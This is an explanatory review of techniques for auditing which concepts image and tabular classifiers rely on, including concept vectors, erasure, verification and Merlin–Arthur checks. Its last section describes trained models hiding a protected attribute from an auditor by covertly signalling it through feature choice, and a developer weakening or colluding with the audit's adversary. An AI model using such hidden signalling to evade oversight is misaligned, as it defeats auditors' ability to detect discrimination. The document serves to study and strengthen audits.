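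The significance test guards against sampling error, but not against correlated concepts. Suppose a network has one activation for "cube" and another for "grey", and its class score depends only on the first, so the gradient is (1, 0). If grey objects in the example images are usually cubes, the vector for "grey" may be (0.6, 0.8). The directional derivative is then 0.6 for every image, so the concept score is 1, the maximum. Repeating the procedure with other random images will change little, so the t-test will find "grey" significant even though the network ignores colour.

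Rane and colleagues cite a real case from celebrity photographs, where beards and neckties appear almost only in pictures of men. The vectors for the two concepts point in nearly the same direction, and moving a generative model's activations along the "necktie" vector also adds facial hair.

The method can also miss a real dependence, because it counts only the sign of the derivative. Under the earlier rule, an image belongs to class one if it contains exactly one of an orange square and a blue circle. Strengthening "blue circle" lowers the class score in a class one image with only the square, but may raise it in one with only the circle. If it does, and both kinds of image are equally common, the concept score is 0.5, although the network relies on the circle in every image.

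A significant score shows that small movements in one direction tend to push the output one way. Separate evidence is needed to show that this direction represents the named concept and nothing else. A score near 0.5 rules out a consistent push, but the output may still depend on that direction.

### Testing by betting

One response to correlated concepts is to control for them. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, measure each concept by how well its vector aligns with an image's activations, and test three null hypotheses, the claims that a test tries to refute:

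- **Global:** the network's score for a class is statistically independent of the concept.
- **Global conditional:** the score is independent of the concept once the values of all the other listed concepts are known.
- **Local:** for one image, fixing the concept at its observed value does not change the distribution of the network's score, given a chosen set of other concepts that are also fixed.

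A test can easily reject the global hypothesis even when the network does not use the concept. In Teneggi and Sulam's example, "stick" may predict a network's score for "dog" because dogs often appear with sticks, but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known. They also point out that a linear classifier can ignore a concept's direction and still give scores that depend statistically on the concept, because other activations vary with it.

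The test of the conditional hypothesis is a betting game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, one image at a time:

1. Record the network's score and the image's concept values.
2. Draw a substitute value for the tested concept, choosing among values that are plausible given the image's other concepts, without looking at the network's score.
3. Apply a function, fitted to earlier images, that tries to tell real combinations from substituted ones. The payoff κ lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the real combination scores higher.
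4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + vκ, where v is the fraction of the wealth at stake.

If the null hypothesis is true, the real and substitute values are interchangeable, so the average payoff is zero whatever the betting strategy. The probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can reject the null hypothesis as soon as wealth reaches 20.

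The gambler's wealth grows faster when the dependence is stronger. If the gambler stakes half of the wealth on each image, a constant payoff of 0.4 multiplies wealth by 1.2 per image, and it reaches the rejection threshold of 20 after 17 images. With a constant payoff of 0.1, this takes 62 images. Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by these rejection times, although they have no statistical guarantee for the times themselves.

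Testing many concepts raises the risk that some will pass by luck. The first rejections therefore require more wealth than later ones. With 20 concepts and α at 5%, the first requires a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the twentieth 20. This keeps the expected share of rejections that are false below 5%.

On simulated data with known dependences, the tests kept false alarms within the permitted 5% and rejected the null hypothesis faster when the dependence was stronger. But one version of the conditional test never rejected the null hypothesis, however strong the dependence, because it compared real and substituted combinations with a linear function that could not detect the difference. A failure to reject may therefore result from a poor choice of function or too little data.

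The conditional test also has trouble with perfect shortcuts. Suppose that in the test images every cube is grey and no other object is. If an image contains a cube, the only plausible substitute for "grey" is "grey" itself, so every payoff is zero and wealth stays at 1, even if the network relies on colour alone. The same happens when the tester examines "cube", so both concepts appear unimportant.

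Badly measured concepts can cause the opposite error. If the network relies only on shape but the value for "cube" is a noisy measure of shape, the value for "grey" may carry some of the missing information about shape. The test can then correctly reject independence, and the tester can wrongly conclude that the network uses colour. The 5% limit also assumes that the substitute values come from the right distribution, which, outside their simulations, the researchers have to estimate from data.

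### ICON decomposition

Rane and colleagues also consider all the concepts together, but they measure how much each one contributes to a layer. Their ICON decomposition divides the variance of the activations among the listed concepts, the true label and an unexplained remainder:

Σ importance(concept) + importance(label) + unexplained share = 1.

The method first finds the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of activations that have the largest covariance. It removes this pair from the data and repeats the search until a new pair adds less than 1%. It then divides each pair's explained variance among the original concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each later concept receives only the variance that the earlier ones have not explained.

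Suppose a patient's sex explains 30% of a layer's variance and income explains 10%, but sex also explains 8 of those 10 points. Counting each concept separately gives 40%, which includes the overlap twice. ICON assigns 30% to sex and the remaining 2% to income. The data alone cannot determine which concept the overlap belongs to, and Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms.

They tested the rule on simulated images for which they knew the true importance of each concept. Only 15 of the 100 available concepts influenced the images. ICON's error, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the output, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, one older statistical method did slightly better than ICON. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that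 linear probes gave to the irrelevant ones grew at least eightfold, while the importance ICON gave them grew by at most a fifth.

The skin-cancer experiments tested whether ICON detects a planted shortcut. Rane and colleagues trained ten networks on data in which between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images contained the lens artefact. At the output, the lens's share of the importance ICON assigned to the listed concepts and classes rose from about 0% to 43%. When 90% of the melanoma images contained the lens, it accounted for 7 percentage points of the network's accuracy on data like its training data.

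ICON also did well at avoiding false alarms. For the network trained without the lens, it gave the lens a share below 1% in the last two layers, even when the lens and melanoma were almost perfectly correlated in the auditing images. The researchers then pasted a timestamp that no network had seen in training into a varying proportion of the images with the lens. ICON again gave it less than 1%. The original version of concept activation vectors gave it between 0.5% and 11%, and the result varied widely between similar collections of images.

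The detection test was easier than it may appear, because the lens appeared in only 10% of the melanoma images used for the audit. If a shortcut accompanied the label almost perfectly in the auditing images, ICON's rule could assign the shared variance to the label and hide the shortcut. An auditor therefore needs images in which one appears without the other. The listed concepts and classes also left about 80% or more of the variance in the hidden layers unexplained, which may contain unlisted concepts or listed ones that the network encodes nonlinearly.

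Two brain-scan studies show how to follow up a result. In the first, a network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex no longer predicted drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This drop is much stronger evidence that the original network relied on sex than ICON's decomposition alone.

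In the second, a network estimated people's ages. A probe ranked employment status highest after age, whereas ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to all the other concepts combined. A conditional independence test on eight candidate concepts found small dependences on three, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age. This agreement is encouraging but depends a little on the cut-off, because blood pressure, with a p-value of 0.0065, narrowly missed the threshold of 0.00625.

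A large ICON share is a good reason to investigate a concept, and Rane and colleagues recommend confirming the result with other tests. A share near zero makes it less likely that the network relies strongly on the concept in a linear way, provided the auditing images separate the concept from the label and from stronger concepts.

### Erasing a concept

Another approach is to remove the concept from the activations and see whether the decision changes. Removing the concept without damaging anything else is difficult. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) solves this problem for linear methods, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) still uses it as its main general-purpose eraser.

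The central theorem is that no linear predictor of the concept can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the average activations are the same with and without the concept. The usual training losses, such as cross-entropy, are convex. One direction of the proof replaces each activation vector with its group's average, which never increases a linear predictor's expected convex loss. If the two averages are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for both groups, so it could not have beaten a constant guess before the replacement.

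Among all linear edits that make the averages equal, LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least. For a yes-or-no concept it simplifies to

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where x is the activation vector, μ its overall average, Σ its covariance matrix and δ the difference between the averages with and without the concept. The fraction estimates how strongly the concept is present, and the edit subtracts that amount of δ. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that simply deleting a concept's direction is the same edit if the activations have zero mean, unit variance and no correlations.

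The LEACE paper erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT, an early language model. An older method had to remove 360 dimensions and still left some of the information behind, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The edit had its largest effect in layer 11, although probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. This is direct evidence that the layer where a concept is easiest to read isn't necessarily the layer where it matters most.

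They also erased parts of speech from every layer of larger models and measured how well the models predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). As a control, they erased random directions instead. The last column is for a predictor that predicts from how often each word or word fragment occurs and ignores the context.

| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
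| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The control shows that not every edit of this size does similar harm, so the erased directions mattered. But Pythia 12B ended up worse than a predictor that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information alone should not have that effect, so the edit probably also disrupted other computations.

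### What erasure can miss or damage

An activation can have the same average in images with and without a concept and still reveal whether the concept is present. Suppose the activation is always 0 in images without the concept. In images with it, the activation is 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a later layer can still identify the concept perfectly by checking whether the activation is 0.

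Even a linear score can remain useful here. If both groups are equally common, the rule "above 0.5 means the concept is present" is right in seven cases out of eight. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers convex losses but not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUC.

A classifier with several classes can also pass on the erased information. If three classes have the linear scores 2h, 1 and −2h, where h is the activation from the example, the second class scores highest when h is 0, the first when h is 1 and the third when h is −3. The predicted class therefore reveals whether the concept was present. *LEACE* acknowledges that this kind of leak can occur when a second classifier takes the first one's class probabilities as input.

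Concept erasers designed for one kind of nonlinear predictor tend to fail against others, and the LEACE researchers conjecture that no practical method can protect against all of them without destroying useful information. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE, an eraser trained adversarially against a predictor of the concept, but that predictor is also linear.

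Erasure can also remove too much. The network in the earlier example has one activation for "cube" and one for "grey", each either 0 or 1. Half of the scenes are grey, and a cube is present in 90% of the grey scenes and 10% of the others. The average difference δ between grey and other scenes is (0.8, 1), so erasing "grey" also shifts the "cube" activation. In a grey scene with a cube, the "cube" activation drops from 1 to 0.6. If the network recognises a cube only when this activation is above 0.7, it would now miss the cube, and a tester would wrongly conclude that it had relied on colour.

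A newer method, SPLINCE, erases a concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. This protects the information needed for the task, but it cannot work if the concept and the label coincide perfectly, because the same covariance would have to be both zero and unchanged.

Erasure over the whole data set can also leave the concept readable within a single class. The LEACE researchers removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. One likely reason is that giving women and men the same average representation overall does not guarantee the same average among nurses or among surgeons.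 *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes global erasure from erasure within each group defined by the task.

If erasure changes the network's decisions and random edits of the same size do not, the network depends on something in the erased directions. The tester still has to show that this is the intended concept and not a correlated one. If the decisions stay the same, the network did not need the erased linear information at that layer to classify those images. It may still use nonlinear information about the concept, or rely on the concept in other images with no other evidence to use.

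### Causal abstraction

A more ambitious test compares the network with a complete algorithm. For the rule "large cube and large cylinder", the algorithm checks for each object and then combines the two answers. The tester looks for a map that divides the activations into a part for the cube, a part for the cylinder and a remainder. The tester then runs the network on a scene with only the cylinder, replaces the cube part with the cube part from a scene that contains the cube, and runs the rest of the network. If the network now outputs class 1, and its outputs after other swaps also match the algorithm's, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

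Most researchers use linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without this restriction, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild conditions. Different inputs usually produce different activations, so a sufficiently powerful map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's result, and set activations that lead to the required output. Because the map itself runs the algorithm, the match reveals nothing about how the network normally computes. In the paper's experiments, such maps perfectly matched an algorithm to randomly initialised language models that could not do the task.

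Using only linear maps avoids this problem but misses nonlinear encodings, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that questions about what a network computes are best explored together with generalisation and prediction. A tester can check whether a map correctly predicts the effects of swaps on inputs not used to fit it, and whether the same procedure fails on an untrained network. A match that passes both checks is good evidence that the network uses the algorithm on similar inputs. Failing to find a match rules out only the kinds of map the tester tried.

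Researchers don't need to choose a map if the network itself computes its decision from concepts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds image classifiers so that the contributions of the concepts add up exactly to the score for each class, which makes a separate estimate of importance unnecessary. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus". But the network learns its concepts without names, so people still have to work out what each one detects, as they do when labelling neurons.

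## Can formal verification prove statements about concepts?

Formal verification can prove rules about a network's internal values, but it cannot prove that the concept names researchers attach to those values are right. Its advantage over the tests in the previous section, which examine particular images, is that a proof holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has collected.

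### How a verification tool works

A verification tool is a program, not a player in a game like Arthur. Its user supplies a network f, a region X of inputs and a property ψ of the output. The tool then tries to settle whether

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true.

A formal verifier searches a given region of inputs for a counterexample, an input that violates a given property. It returns a counterexample if it finds one, and it proves the property for that region if it can show that none exists. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), researchers mostly study local robustness, meaning that a classifier gives the right class to every image within a small distance of a given one.

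Suppose a network takes one number x between −1 and 1 and computes two hidden values, h₁ = max(x, 0) and h₂ = max(−x, 0). Its output is h₁ + h₂, and the user wants to prove that the output stays below 1.5.

1. The tool first bounds the hidden values. Both lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2, which is not enough for a proof.
2. It then splits the region at zero. If x is positive or zero, h₂ is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and the output is again at most 1.
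3. The property holds in both halves, so it holds in the whole region.

The first bound was too loose because it allowed both hidden values to be 1 at once, which no input can cause. Splitting into cases solves this, but each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases. Ten such neurons can give up to 1,024 cases, and a hundred can give more than 10³⁰. Tighter bounds let good tools skip most of them. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) points out that the general problem is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

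An annual competition tests what verification tools can handle. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 benchmarks include VGG-16, an image network from 2014, and a vision transformer. Time limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours, so a benchmark with 100 images allows at most 3.6 minutes per image on average. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with splitting and runs on a graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

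Rounding causes a further difficulty, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin, so one tool could in principle prove a property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the specification exactly, but Ladner and colleagues concede that counterexamples very close to a boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

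The larger obstacle for intended concepts is that a robustness proof covers only a small region around an image. If no pixel may change by more than a few per cent, the region around a picture of a grey cube contains no picture of a red one, so the proof cannot show that the classifier ignores colour. Proving that directly would require a mathematical description of every image that shows a large cube, which nobody has.

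### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Instead of choosing the property in advance, a user can ask which features are enough to guarantee a decision. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, answered this question for neural networks. An abductive explanation of the decision on an input v is a set S of features for which

for every x in the range: if xⱼ = vⱼ for all j in S, then f(x) = f(v),

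and no smaller part of S has this property. In other words, fixing these features guarantees the decision, whatever the others are.

Take a classifier with three yes-or-no features, "cylinder", "cube" and "grey". It names class 1 if there is a cylinder together with a cube, or together with something grey. The current scene has all three features, so it belongs to class 1. The procedure of Ignatiev and colleagues tries to drop one feature at a time:

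1. Drop "cube". A cylinder and something grey still guarantee class 1, so "cube" is unnecessary.
2. Drop "cylinder". Without a cylinder the decision changes, so "cylinder" stays.
3. Drop "grey". If the cube and the grey both disappear, the decision changes, so "grey" stays.

The result is {cylinder, grey}. Starting with "grey" would have given {cylinder, cube}, which looks like the intended rule. Both explanations are correct, so an auditor who computes only one may miss the shortcut, depending on which concept comes first.

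A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the decision while the others stay fixed. In the example these are {cylinder} and {cube, grey}. Removing only the grey does not change the decision, because the cube is enough to preserve it. A test that edits one feature at a time would therefore miss the classifier's dependence on colour in this scene, which the pair {cube, grey} reveals.

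The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets of features that share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this duality, which lets a program find explanations of one kind from those of the other. A feature therefore belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states, so a complete list of either kind includes every feature that can matter to the decision on this input.

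In 2018 the method was practical only for tiny networks. For networks with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons that distinguished two digits, an explanation took about 53 seconds to compute and kept 64% of the 784 pixels on average. The explanation again depended on the order in which the program tried to remove pixels. When it started from the top left corner, the explanation ended up at the bottom of the image. Ignatiev and colleagues concede that such an explanation is logically correct but gives a user no reasonable hint about why the network chose the class.

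### Proving it on a smaller network

Bassan and colleagues speed up the search by replacing the network with a smaller one. They merge neurons that behave alike and calculate how much error merging them can introduce. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range of scores that always contains the original network's score. If the right class scores highest throughout these ranges, the selected features are also sufficient for the original network.

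If the ranges overlap, the tool finds a counterexample on the small network and tests it on the original. If the original's decision also changes, the feature must stay in the explanation. If not, the small network was too crude, so the tool splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

A simplified example in the paper uses a network with three inputs and three hidden neurons to test whether fixing the third input alone guarantees class 2. Merging all three hidden neurons into one gives a score between 4 and 28 for class 1 and between 17 and 59 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether class 2 always scores higher. Merging only two of the neurons narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, so class 2 always scores higher and fixing the third input is enough.

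The experiments used MNIST digits, small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives the average time per image. It also gives the share of images for which Anchors and SIS, two faster methods that rely on sampling instead of proof, found a set of features that really was sufficient.

| Data set | Full network (s) | With merging (s) | Time saved | Anchors sufficient | SIS sufficient |
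|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 207.8 | 122.0 | 41% | 25% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 36% | 3% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 23,504 | 10,235 | 56% | 17% | 6% |

Merging also helps when the tool has little time. After 100 seconds on a digit, the explanation contained 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 when the tool worked on the full network. But explaining one traffic sign still takes nearly three hours. The guarantee is also narrower than in the original definition, because the remaining pixels may vary only within a small distance of their actual values. The explanation is still a set of pixels, so it is as ambiguous about concepts as a heatmap.

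### Minimal sets of concepts

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines explanations in terms of concepts instead of pixels. It divides a network into an encoder, which turns an image into activations, and a head, which turns the activations into a class. A concept-based abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the head's decision no matter which other concepts are erased. A concept-based contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the decision.

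The concept vectors come from CLIP's text encoder, which needs only captions such as "a photo of a forest", not labelled images. One linear map converts the network's activations into CLIP's space, where the program erases concepts, and another converts the result back for the head to classify.

Canizales and colleagues compare LEACE and another existing eraser with a new one, which they call Ortho. It changes the activations z to

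r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t).

The columns of C are the concept vectors, G is CᵀC, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse if one exists. The vector t lists the desired score for each concept, which is zero if the program should erase the concept and its current score otherwise. This edit changes the activations the least of all edits that produce these scores. If the concept vectors are at right angles and have length 1, the edit subtracts each erased concept's component.

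Checking an abductive explanation directly from its definition is infeasible, because with 300 concepts, a set of two leaves 2²⁹⁸ combinations of the others to test. The program instead relies on the assumption that if the head still makes its original decision with some concepts erased, restoring one of them won't change that decision. It then only has to test the case where all the other concepts are erased, which takes a single run of the head.

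This assumption, called monotonicity, often fails. When the researchers took explanations that had passed the test and restored up to ten random concepts, the decision stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of the checks, depending on the network and the images. A set that the program reports as sufficient may therefore not be sufficient, and the researchers defend the abductive explanations only "in a probabilistic sense".

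The contrastive explanations have a firmer basis, because a single run of the head shows that erasing the set changes the decision, whether or not monotonicity holds. Canizales and colleagues also prove that their simplified definition identifies the right minimal sets without assuming monotonicity. However, two of their three algorithms shrink a set by removing one concept at a time, which can miss a smaller explanation. Suppose erasing "cube", "grey" and "metal" together changes the decision and erasing any two of them does not, but erasing "grey" alone does. These two algorithms would stop at all three concepts. The third algorithm tries single concepts before pairs, which avoids this problem, but the researchers limited it to sets of at most two.

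The experiments covered five networks: CLIP, plus a ResNet18 and a VGG19 for each of two data sets, RIVAL10 (photographs of animals and objects) and EuroSAT (satellite images). An image often had hundreds of explanations, but a few explanations covered most images. For each of the four image groups in the main results, five or fewer explanations covered the whole group with at least one eraser. Short explanations covered more images than long ones.

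Some results would worry a designer, because keeping "forest" was enough for some photographs of deer, and "harbour" for some ships. Others are hard to interpret. For satellite images of annual crops, the most widely shared explanations for CLIP included "fairy" and "coal". CLIP may be using these concepts as shortcuts, or their vectors may respond to something else in the images.

### How much depends on erasure

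The number of explanations found for the same network varies widely with the eraser. For photographs of cars that a ResNet18 classified correctly, one algorithm found an average of about 1,600 contrastive explanations per image with Ortho, 167 with LEACE and 56 with SpLiCE. Limits on the search explain part of the difference, but the explanations evidently reflect the eraser as well as the network.

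Canizales and colleagues also checked whether a concept stays erased after the translation back from CLIP. They trained a linear probe to detect "horns" in each network's own activations and compared the probe's scores at three stages.

| Network | Original activations | Translated there and back | Same, with "horns" erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
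| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

The score did not fall to zero in any of the three. For VGG19, the translation alone lowered the score more than the erasure did, so a change in the network's decision could come from the translation. If its decision stays the same, it could still be relying on what is left of "horns". The researchers suggest that the many irrelevant concepts in VGG19's explanations may come from poor maps rather than the network's logic.

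Another gap is that the program does not erase concepts missing from its vocabulary. If a network relies on grass and "grass" is not in the vocabulary, "forest" may look sufficient only because the grass is still there. The vocabulary contained 150 to 300 concepts, and the researchers excluded images whose class stayed the same even after every listed concept was erased.

### Rules written in concepts

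A designer may want to check a rule instead of a single decision, for example that everything the network classifies as a stop sign is red. If a linear classifier detects "red" from the network's activations a, then "red" means that w · a > θ for some learned weights w and threshold θ. A verification tool can handle linear conditions like this one. A counterexample to the rule is an activation vector a that the network's remaining layers classify as a stop sign even though w · a ≤ θ.

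Suppose two activations, a₁ and a₂, both lie between 0 and 1. "Red" means a₁ > 0.5, and the head names a stop sign when 2a₁ + a₂ > 2. The rule to prove is that every input named a stop sign is also "red". It holds because a₂ is at most 1, so 2a₁ must exceed 1. But if a₂ can reach 1.5, the activations (0.3, 1.5) give 2.1 and break the rule. The proof depends on the range, so the user has to know which activations real images produce. If the range is too narrow, the proof doesn't cover some images, and if it is too wide, there can be counterexamples that no image would cause.

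In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) designed a logical language for such rules. They linked a vision network's activations to CLIP's so that users can write concepts in ordinary words. They demonstrated the method on a ResNet for RIVAL10. Canizales and colleagues build on the same link.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, object that CLIP may fail to distinguish concepts with similar names or appearances, such as "circle" and "octagon". They also object that the method reads all concepts from one layer, although simple ones such as colours may be clearer in earlier layers than in later ones. They propose training a small linear classifier for each concept on labelled images, at whichever layer suits that concept, and then searching for small changes to an image that break a rule.

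The search needs a number to push down, so they give the rule a degree of truth between 0 and 1. One way to write this for "red and octagonal implies stop sign" is

truth = 1 − red × octagonal × (1 − stop sign).

If the network's scores are 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.95 for stop sign, the rule's truth value is 0.96. An ordinary attack might make the sign look less red, lowering both the red and stop-sign scores to 0.1. The truth value is then still 0.93, because the rule applies only to red signs. If the stop-sign score drops to 0.1 while the other two scores stay the same, the truth value falls to 0.35 because the network's scores are inconsistent under the rule.

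Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that every wrong output that counts as a success here also counts as one in an ordinary attack, and they call this a reduced search space. But having fewer acceptable outputs does not make the search easier, because the set of images to search is the same and counterexamples may be rarer within it.

In 2025 they only hypothesised that training on such counterexamples would make networks more robust and more consistent. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested this on image networks and a code-processing task, in a longer paper with the same main title. They report that the retrained networks relied less on misleading properties and were about as robust as networks given ordinary adversarial training. As with Morgana, a failed attack does not prove that the rule holds.

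Proofs are simpler when the network's last step consists of logic rules, as in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*. For the related model in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025), a standard verification tool can check, for example, that whenever the model predicts "black wings", it predicts neither "white wings" nor the class "pigeon". The formula it checks includes a variable for each rule that the network might pick, so the proof covers every choice of rule. However, the proof takes the predicted concept as given and doesn't show that the bird in the image has black wings.

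### From a vector to a concept

Every proof in this section that mentions a concept is about a formula in which "red" is only a name for a learned vector or a predicted value. As with the Merlin–Arthur bound, the user has to check separately what the name stands for. If the "red" detector responds to the shape of a sign, the network can satisfy "every stop sign is red" and still classify a green sign as a stop sign, and a stronger verification tool would not detect the error.

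The best argument for such proofs is that they reduce a question about a whole network to a question about one detector. Suppose a tool has proved the stop-sign rule for all activations that real images produce, and tests show that the "red" detector responds to at most 1% of images with nothing red in them. Then the network can classify at most 1% of those images as stop signs.

For a single rule and a finished network, a developer could use the same test images to measure directly how often the network calls them stop signs, and would probably get a lower figure. The proof is more useful when many rules share a detector, because one set of measurements then serves all of them. It also helps when a developer retrains only the head, because a new proof can replace a new round of image tests as long as the earlier layers and the detector stay the same.

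Counterexamples, like Morgana's successful attacks, are easy to confirm. If a tool returns an actual image that the network classifies as "stop sign" despite a low "red" score, a person can look at it and see what went wrong. If the sign is visibly red, the detector has missed the colour, and if it isn't, the classifier has accepted a stop sign of the wrong colour.

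## Can an outside auditor rely on the check when the developer is not trusted?

An outside auditor can rely on a Merlin–Arthur check of a dishonest developer's classifier only if the auditor controls the test data, the adversary and the concept extractor, and knows that the audited model is the one in use. Normally the developer supplies the model, its explanations and perhaps the data, and may want to hide what the model's decisions depend on. Explanations computed after training are a poor safeguard because, as Wäldchen and colleagues point out, researchers have shown that developers can manipulate many kinds of them.

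### Hiding an attribute

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether an employer could use a Merlin–Arthur classifier to hire only men and hide the reason. They used the UCI Census Income data, with a test set of 9,826 people, half of them men. Arthur had to name each person's sex, and Merlin could send him only one of that person's 11 attributes, which included "sex" itself.

To give Merlin a reason to hide the attribute, the researchers added a penalty to his loss:

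L′_Merlin = L_Merlin + β s_sex,

where s_sex is 1 if he sends "sex" and 0 otherwise. They trained Arthur either without regard to soundness (γ = 0) or with two thirds of the weight on it (γ = 0.67). When soundness counted, they kept only versions of the players with a soundness of at least 90%.

| Weight on soundness (γ) | Penalty (β) | What Merlin sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "Sex" | Arthur decides by sex, openly |
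| 0 | 3.5 | "Education" for men, "working hours" for women | Arthur decides by sex, secretly |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | "Sex" | Arthur decides by sex, openly |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other attributes | Arthur names the right sex for only 45% of people |

In the secret version, as in the example of the sea and the sky, everyone has both features, here an education and working hours, so Merlin signals a person's sex to Arthur by choosing which one to send. Morgana can exploit this by sending a man's working hours, which Arthur takes as a sign of a woman.

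Once soundness counted, this code stopped working, and Merlin had to either accept the penalty or leave Arthur unsure. If "sex" makes Arthur almost certain, sending it adds about β to Merlin's loss. Sending another attribute adds −log p, where p is the probability Arthur then assigns to the right answer. With β = 3.5, sending "sex" gives Merlin a lower loss whenever p is below about 3%, and he began sending it again. With β = 10, p would have to be below 0.005%, so he kept "sex" hidden and Arthur's accuracy fell.

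Wäldchen and colleagues go too far when they call 45% close to chance and conclude that the discrimination ceased. Arthur can abstain, so being right for only 45% of people does not mean he is guessing. Morgana could copy any of Merlin's attributes that misled him. If soundness is 90% and she always finds misleading attributes when they exist, Arthur is therefore wrong for at most 10% of people and abstains for at least 45%. When he does name a sex, he is right at least 82% of the time (45 out of 55). The employer could still sort many applicants by sex, probably through attributes that differ between men and women.

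### Proxy attributes

The researchers had removed "marital status" and "relationship" from the data because both strongly indicate a person's sex and so can serve as proxies for it. When they put them back, with the soundness requirement and the larger penalty in place, Merlin mostly sent "relationship", and Arthur named the right sex for 71% of people.

This does not contradict the theory, which guarantees only that Merlin's features are informative. An entry such as "husband" is informative about sex, and Morgana can't find it in a woman's record. Under the check, the employer has to show the proxy, but Wäldchen and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether using it is acceptable.

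Deleting the protected attribute does not solve the problem either. With "sex" removed from the data, an ordinary network with the same architecture as Arthur still predicted people's sex with 75% accuracy from their education and working hours.

Proxies would be harder to spot in a real hiring audit than in this experiment. In a hiring audit, the classes are "hire" and "reject", so the guarantee concerns information about the hiring decision, not about sex. The auditor therefore has to measure separately how well each selected feature predicts sex. If women make up 80% of the applicants with a certain entry but half of all applicants, the entry deserves attention, even if its name doesn't suggest a link to sex. This calculation requires a record of the applicants' sex, which the employer may not have collected.

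### The auditor's own Morgana

Wäldchen and colleagues propose that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers. For hiring, an audit would go roughly as follows:

1. The auditor collects past applications together with the classifier's decisions, which count as the right answers.
2. Merlin selects features from these applications, and the auditor counts how often Arthur reproduces the decision.
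3. The auditor's own Morgana searches each application for features that make Arthur name the opposite decision.
4. If Arthur passes both tests, the auditor inspects Merlin's features for protected attributes and proxies.

The auditor can't use the developer's Morgana, because the developer could make it weak on purpose. The interactive proofs in *Neural Interactive Proofs* have a trustworthy verifier, but here the developer supplies both Merlin and Arthur, so the auditor has to allow for collusion between them. The auditor therefore can't rely on the earlier reason for optimism, that an honest developer's Merlin would arrive at uninformative features only by chance.

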